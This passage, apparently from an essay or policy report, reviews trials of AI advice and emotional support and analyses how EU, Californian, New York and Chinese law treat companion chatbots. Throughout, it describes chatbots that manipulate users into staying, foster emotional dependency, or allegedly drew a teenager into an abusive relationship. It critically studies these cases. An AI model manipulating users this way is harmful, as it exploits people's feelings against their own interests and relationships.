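The best-known null result comes from a study of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to the model for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. Even when the advice concerned the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it.

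Advice from the model did not measurably improve participants' wellbeing compared with talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of wellbeing. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the reported rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also slightly improved later wellbeing compared with impersonal advice, but not compared with the hobby group.

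The 75.6% may be inflated, because 59.5% of the people who had chatted about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. When Maier and colleagues looked at an actual donation decision, they detected no effect of advice.

This trial provides little evidence about emotional skill, because one conversation is too short to train anybody and the researchers measured wellbeing, not ability. The early dip isn't much of an objection, since facing a problem is less pleasant than talking about gardening. Wang and colleagues predict that support which builds people's ability to cope will bring as much immediate relief as pure comfort, or slightly less.

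### Who has trouble a year later?

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed 114 American adults for much longer. These adults had taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024 and answered another survey a year after it ended. "Problematic use" meant use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life.

People who had been more motivated to use AI reported more problematic use a year later, whether their motive was escape, company, entertainment or getting things done. The standardised coefficients ranged from 0.20 for practical motives to 0.33 for social ones, but the sample was too small to rank them reliably. Emotional use, meaning turning to AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties, accounted for most of the link. For overall motivation, the part explained by emotional use was 0.32, and the part explained by how often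 people used AI was 0.10.

Suh and colleagues' study can't show that managing feelings with AI weakens self-control. They measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so either could have come first. The two measures also overlap. The researchers based their problematic-use scale on one that includes turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety, and they did not drop that item. Someone who uses AI to manage her feelings will therefore score higher on problematic use partly by definition.

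Serious trouble was also rare. The average score was 1.62 out of 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. People who dropped out before the last survey were more impulsive and more likely to have a mental-health condition, so the study probably missed some of the people at greatest risk.

The original experiment is a better test of cause because it randomly assigned some people to use AI for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day. A year later, their problematic use did not differ significantly from that of people who had carried on as normal. But with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the comparison could reliably detect only effects larger than about half a standard deviation.

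Two other findings are only suggestive. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had given up AI for two weeks felt more competent and autonomous two weeks after the break ended. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophantic AI had no effect on intellectual humility.

### Do the helpful systems have something in common?

Design may explain the better results. Four features seem likely to build skill: an end point, exercises between sessions, referral to other people and some disagreement with the user.

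| | Flourish | Therabot | GPT-4o advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **End point** | None, and it rewards unbroken use with streaks | Prompts stopped after four weeks, but access continued | One 20-minute session |
| **Exercises between sessions** | Journals, compliments, walks | Strategies for problems as they arise | Suggestions, with no later session to review them |
| **Referral to other people** | Encourages contact with others and professional help | Offers crisis lines at the press of a button | Researchers gave out details of mental-health support |
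| **Willingness to disagree** | Helps users rethink unhelpful thoughts | Asks users to step back and ask why they feel as they do | Not tested separately |

Flourish has three of the four features, but none of these systems gradually makes itself unnecessary, and Flourish's streaks and reminders resemble those other apps use to keep people coming back. The trials can't show which features mattered, because each tested a whole product. Luettgau and colleagues randomised one related feature, whether the model gave actionable or general advice, but found no detectable difference in wellbeing. Actionable advice differs somewhat from an exercise, though, because nobody followed up the next day to ask how it had gone.

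The comparison groups may explain the different results as much as the designs do. The Flourish and Therabot teams compared chatbot users with people on a waiting list, while Luettgau and colleagues compared one AI conversation with another. The students who used Flourish's chatbot, Sunnie, might also have felt better if they had spent the six weeks chatting to it about their hobbies.

Willingness to disagree is the best supported of the four features, but the evidence, which comes from the feedback in *IMBUE*, is indirect. Systems may have few examples to learn it from. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify 300 replies from human supporters in a standard collection of emotional-support conversations. Of these replies, 22% were general suggestions, 10% were prompts to contact other people, and only 4% encouraged the person to see the situation differently.

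### A trial that takes the chatbot away

Hardly any studies test people's emotional skills after the AI support ends. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, a trial of the therapy chatbot Woebot, did not follow up with participants after the two weeks of use. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) used better comparisons, assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or neither, but it measured depression, anxiety and wellbeing rather than emotional skill.

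The closest model for testing this is *Rehearsal* (2023), a small study of conflict training. All 40 participants watched a video and read a summary of strategies, and half also practised on simulated conflicts with feedback. Everyone then had to handle a conflict without help or notes, facing a researcher who didn't know which training they had received. This is the right kind of test, but it came straight after training, and no group received only comfort.

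A fuller trial would randomly assign people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

1. **Coaching.** The chatbot asks people to name their own feelings, suggests something to try before the next session, and tells them when their account of a quarrel seems unfair.
2. **Comforting.** The same model, with the same memory and session length, sympathises, reassures and drafts messages for them.
3. **No AI.** People handle their feelings however they otherwise would.

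Access would then end. After two weeks, long enough for people to get over missing the chatbot, each participant would have a difficult conversation with an actor who, say, accuses them of letting a friend down. Judges who didn't know which group each participant was in would rate how well they listened, kept their temper and stated their case. The researchers would repeat the test with a new scenario at six months, and ask a friend or relative how each participant had been handling real disagreements. They should also record how capable participants felt, to see whether their confidence still matched their performance.

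Without the no-AI group, a gap in emotional skill between people the AI coached and people it comforted could mean either that coaching built skill or that comfort weakened it.

Such a trial would need to be fairly large. Rearranging the earlier formula for the smallest detectable effect gives the number of people needed in each group:

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8}{d}\right)^2$$

To detect a difference of 0.3 SD between any two groups, each group would need about 175 people at the end of the study. If a quarter dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 700 people in total, or nearly 1,600 to detect a difference of 0.2 SD. Recruiting that many is feasible, since Luettgau and colleagues recruited more than 2,300.

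Taking support away from people who have come to rely on it is harder to justify, so the researchers would have to exclude anyone in crisis and offer human help at the end. They also couldn't stop participants from using ChatGPT during the following six months, but they could record who did. If the comforted group went back to chatbots more often than the other two groups, that would itself be evidence of dependence.

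## Can consent, disclosure and law set the limit?

Researchers running a trial like that would have to tell people in advance that eight weeks with a chatbot might change how they handle their feelings, and let them refuse. When the woman opened her account, she probably just agreed to a page about her data. Nobody asked if she would let a program change what she wants from her sister, and it isn't clear she could have given a useful answer.

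### Agreeing to be changed

People often agree to things that will change what they want. A man who joins a choir may come to love music that bores him now, and someone who starts therapy may hope to stop wanting to drink. We don't treat their agreement as worthless just because they will want different things afterwards. But they know roughly how they will change, and they can ask people who have already been through it.

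Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a system that teaches a foreign language by subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if it operates transparently and its users freely consent. The learner can't notice the influence while it works, but she chose its purpose.

The company behind a companion app doesn't know whether a user will end up calmer, more attached to the chatbot or less patient with her family. An honest consent form would have to read "this may change what you want, in ways we haven't measured", which wouldn't help her much in deciding whether to agree. Asking her again after two months helps less than it seems, because the chatbot may have shaped her answer.

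People can consent more easily to a limit than to a change in their own wants, because they can describe the limit exactly. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will one day inherit land and fears that he will have lost his ideals by then. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks her to. The woman could make a much smaller arrangement by setting the app to close at midnight every night for the next month, whatever she types just before then.

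The company would then be in the wife's position, except that it would earn money by breaking the promise. The lock would also be a mistake on the night her father goes into hospital, so it would need an override that takes a little effort, such as a ten-minute wait. The lock isn't paternalistic, because she chose it, but a midnight closing time for every adult would be, and it would burden night-shift workers and people who can't sleep the most.

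A user's consent can't settle everything, because manipulation can also harm people who never signed up. If a chatbot turns a user against her sister, the sister loses something too.

### Telling people what they already know

New York's AI companion law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The woman would get the notice about sixty times in two months of evenings, but she knew before the first one that she was not talking to a human.

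Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, and the people in most of the chatbot trials knew what they were talking to, but they responded anyway. So a notice that the user is talking to a machine can correct a false belief, but there is little reason to expect it to weaken an attachment that doesn't depend on that belief. The notice will help some people, such as a confused elderly man, a young child, or anyone a scammer has targeted with a chatbot posing as a relative. It could also hurt someone who opens the app because she has nobody to talk to, by reminding her that the chatbot isn't a person.

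The woman doesn't know why the chatbot asks her to stay. A notice could tell her: "We kept this message because people who see it send more replies." On Susser and colleagues' account, the influence would then no longer be hidden. On Klenk's account, the notice would make no difference, because the company would still be choosing words without caring whether they gave her a reason. Some evidence supports trying a notice, since curiosity seems less likely to keep people in a conversation once they suspect manipulation. But a company willing to print one would probably find it easier to drop the message.

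The European Commission's guidelines treat labels as a way to reduce the risk of deception and accept that people may sometimes be misled despite them. That seems right. Like the label on a bottle of whisky, a chatbot label tells people what they are using but does little to treat dependence on it.

### The EU's two bans

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned manipulative AI systems, but only when four conditions hold together:

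1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. That means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

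The ban can apply even when nobody intended the manipulation. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, or because training on human feedback rewards them, so a company couldn't excuse the plea to stay by showing that no employee wrote it. It could still argue that the behaviour was incidental and that it had taken proper precautions. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so it could apply to a case like that of Mike, who openly made his daughter feel guilty.

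Most complaints about chatbots would fail the fourth condition, significant harm. The guidelines give less weight to short-lived, reversible effects unless they occur frequently, and they allow an authority to consider cumulative effects and the number of people affected. If the plea keeps the woman up for another twenty minutes one night, that clearly isn't significant harm, but sixty such nights might be if she began to lose sleep or stopped seeing people.

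Two examples in the guidelines show how small the difference can be between a companion app that is banned and one that isn't. In the first, which the guidelines give as a case of psychological harm, the app's human-like features and emotional cues make users dependent, encourage addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour. The ban doesn't cover the second, a human-like companion that makes users more engaged but does nothing else manipulative that is likely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency". Most of the disputed cases lie between the two, and a regulator would struggle to prove significant harm from the trials so far, which have mostly measured small average effects over a few weeks.

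*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends that the Act itself recognise psychological damage from dependency and emotional manipulation without requiring physical harm. The guidelines already list psychological harm as a separate category, but they don't bind the courts, so writing it into the law would still matter.

Article 5's second ban protects people whose age, disability or specific social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. Like the first ban, it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but a regulator needn't show that anyone's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The guidelines describe a system that simulates human emotion with children in ways that foster unhealthy attachment, which could fall under this ban. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability, because anyone may experience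 it, so a lonely adult has to rely on the first ban. This gap is awkward for companion apps because their main selling point is relieving loneliness.

A separate rule bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act classes emotion recognition in other settings as high-risk, but it defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. This definition excludes a chatbot that infers the woman's sadness from the words "I suppose that's that", though it may include one that infers it from a catch in her voice.

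An amendment will ban AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images from 2 December 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices and Compliance Guide 2026* (2026). The amendment doesn't concern emotional influence.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act treats manipulation in a way close to the philosophers' idea of it, but also requires harm. Because it protects decisions, it would not apply if a company made millions of people slightly gloomier without changing anything they did, even though this case most worries people who object to domination.

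### What California left out

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, covers more products than its title suggests. The text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general-purpose assistant with a memory probably qualifies, and most people who seek companionship from AI use this kind of assistant.

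The duties are narrower. Operators must say that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled. They must also have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and for referring users to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the minor every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test and suggests that companies may want to disclose anyway. The woman isn't misled and isn't a minor, so in California she might never see a notice.

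Earlier versions of the bill went much further. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a duty to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more engagement. That duty was still in the bill when the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee considered it, and the trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill. Another analysis for the California Legislature describes regular third-party audits with published summaries. The enacted law contains neither the duty nor the audits, so it doesn't restrict a chatbot's plea for the user to stay. The trade groups' opposition doesn't prove that they got these provisions removed.

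New York's law, in force since November 2025, has a similar gap. WSHU (2025) reported Governor Kathy Hochul as saying that it required companies to take steps to help limit exploitation, but its two main requirements are the notice and a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Both states' laws mainly address deception about what the chatbot is and failure to respond in a crisis, and leave adults to decide the rest for themselves.

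### China bans dependence by name

China's rules on human-like interaction services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, come closest to the idea that a chatbot can wrong people by weakening their ties to others. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependency or damage users' real relationships. They also may not use emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' rights and interests, or design a service to replace real social interaction.

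Some of the duties are concrete. When a user asks to leave, the provider must end the interaction promptly and must not prolong it to keep her from leaving. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other services of this kind. Providers must give elderly users guidance and safety warnings. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind her that the content is AI-generated and, after every two consecutive hours of use, tell her how long she has been using the service.

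The rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. It is unclear whether they cover a work assistant that someone uses for comfort every night. The Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, agree that the rules need clearer definitions. They also want regulators to consider users' mental state when deciding who is vulnerable.

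Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares an earlier draft of these rules with the two American laws. Xin argues that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and let each user decide how intimate to become with it, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and artificial intimacy as a risk to their social relationships. The contrast is helpful but slightly oversimplified, since California also restricts sexual content for minors.

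The same article that bans dependence also bans content that violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism". Providers must generate calming content for users who exhibit extreme emotions. This is kind to someone in despair after a divorce, but less obviously so to someone who is justifiably furious that officials have demolished her house. Hochschild's question about whose feeling rules win applies to governments at least as much as to companies. A rule against blocking a user's exit carries much less of this danger, because applying it doesn't require anyone to decide what the user ought to feel.

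### Who can act, and what it costs

The penalties differ even more than the duties. The EU fines in the table come from Pingen (2025), and the New York fines come from Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*.

| | Who can act | Maximum penalty or remedy | Does it cover the plea to stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | National authorities, on their own initiative or after a complaint | €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover | Only if significant harm is likely |
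| **California** | Anyone whom a violation injures | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | No |
| **New York** | The state attorney general | $15,000 a day | No |
| **China** | The Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | RMB 200,000 (about $30,000), or an order to stop the service | Yes, if it obstructs her exit |

The EU's ban is hard to trigger and China's is fairly easy to trigger, but the EU's fines are much larger. A company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion could owe €70 million in the EU and at most about $30,000 in China. In China, the company would probably worry more about being kept out of app stores, which must check that a service has completed its safety assessment before listing it.

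Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* points out that New Yorkers can't sue under their state's AI companion law. Californians can sue under theirs, but only over an injury caused by a breach of the law's specific duties. Becoming too attached to a chatbot that made every required disclosure wouldn't qualify.

### The American inquiry and lawsuits

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the orders are not findings against the companies.

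Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship and that the company had designed the product in a way that endangered children. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead and said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. Judges assume the allegations are true when deciding whether a case can go ahead, so her ruling didn't establish any of them.

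In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. The case ended before a jury could decide whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death, and it left the speech question open. A trial might also have made public Character.AI's instructions to its models and its internal tests.

Free speech law affects which rules could survive in the United States. A law that forbids a chatbot to write "I'll miss you" restricts particular words, including for adults who want to read them, while a law that makes the software stop when someone leaves looks more like product regulation. Governments that want to limit emotional influence without banning what people may read therefore have a practical reason to start by regulating how the product behaves.

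### Duties a designer could meet

Letting users leave freely is the easiest duty to defend. When a user says goodbye, the chatbot would say goodbye too, without asking a question, hinting at something unsaid or mentioning its own feelings. The user loses nothing, since she can keep talking if she wants to. The one exception is a farewell that suggests she may harm herself, which calls for a different reply.

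Inspectors could check compliance cheaply with simulated users. If *n* test goodbyes produce no manipulative reply, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, so to show that the rate is below *p* they need about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

clean goodbyes in a row. To show a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000, and software can run those in a day. They should include vague farewells such as "I ought to sleep" as well as "bye", or companies will build a filter for the word "bye".

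Break reminders are a weaker idea. If the woman talks to the chatbot for 90 minutes every evening, she will spend 90 hours on it in sixty days without seeing a reminder that appears only after two or three hours of continuous use. Such reminders catch long sessions, but the worry in her case is the daily habit. A weekly total, with a limit she sets herself, would fit the problem better.

Limits on claims of need would stop a chatbot from telling a user that it is lonely, or that it exists only for her. But someone who asks a chatbot to play a jealous vampire has asked for lines like these, and it would be silly to forbid them in fiction. A sensible rule might allow them in a story that an adult has chosen, but never by default or in reply to a real goodbye.

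Testing over many sessions is expensive but hard to replace, because the guidelines are right that psychological harm can accumulate without being immediately apparent. China requires a safety assessment before launch and another when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. Regulators could use a similar threshold to require month-long trials only for larger services, exempting projects such as a student's hobby app. The Chinese assessment covers how long people use a service but apparently not whether they become lonelier or less able to cope.

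Such duties can also threaten privacy. Xinhua (2026) reports that the Chinese rules require platforms to detect emotional distress, and a company can't do that without analysing what people confide. Detectors will also make mistakes. Suppose one user in a thousand is in danger, and a detector catches 90% of those users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 900 people in danger and 9,990 who aren't, or about eleven false alarms for each real one. In New York or California, a user flagged by mistake sees a helpline number she didn't need. Chinese providers must promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact when they detect a threat to life, so a false alarm there could lead to a relative being called.

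A company could give independent researchers data without letting them read anyone's conversations. The data could include the distribution of weekly hours, the share of conversations that continue after a goodbye, and the results of tests comparing two versions of a reply. California's annual reports, which begin in July 2027, will contain none of this. They will cover the company's suicide protocols and how many times it referred someone to a crisis service, and the law allows them to include nothing else. Referrals could rise because users are in more distress, because there are more users or because the detector has improved, and nobody outside the company will be able to tell which.
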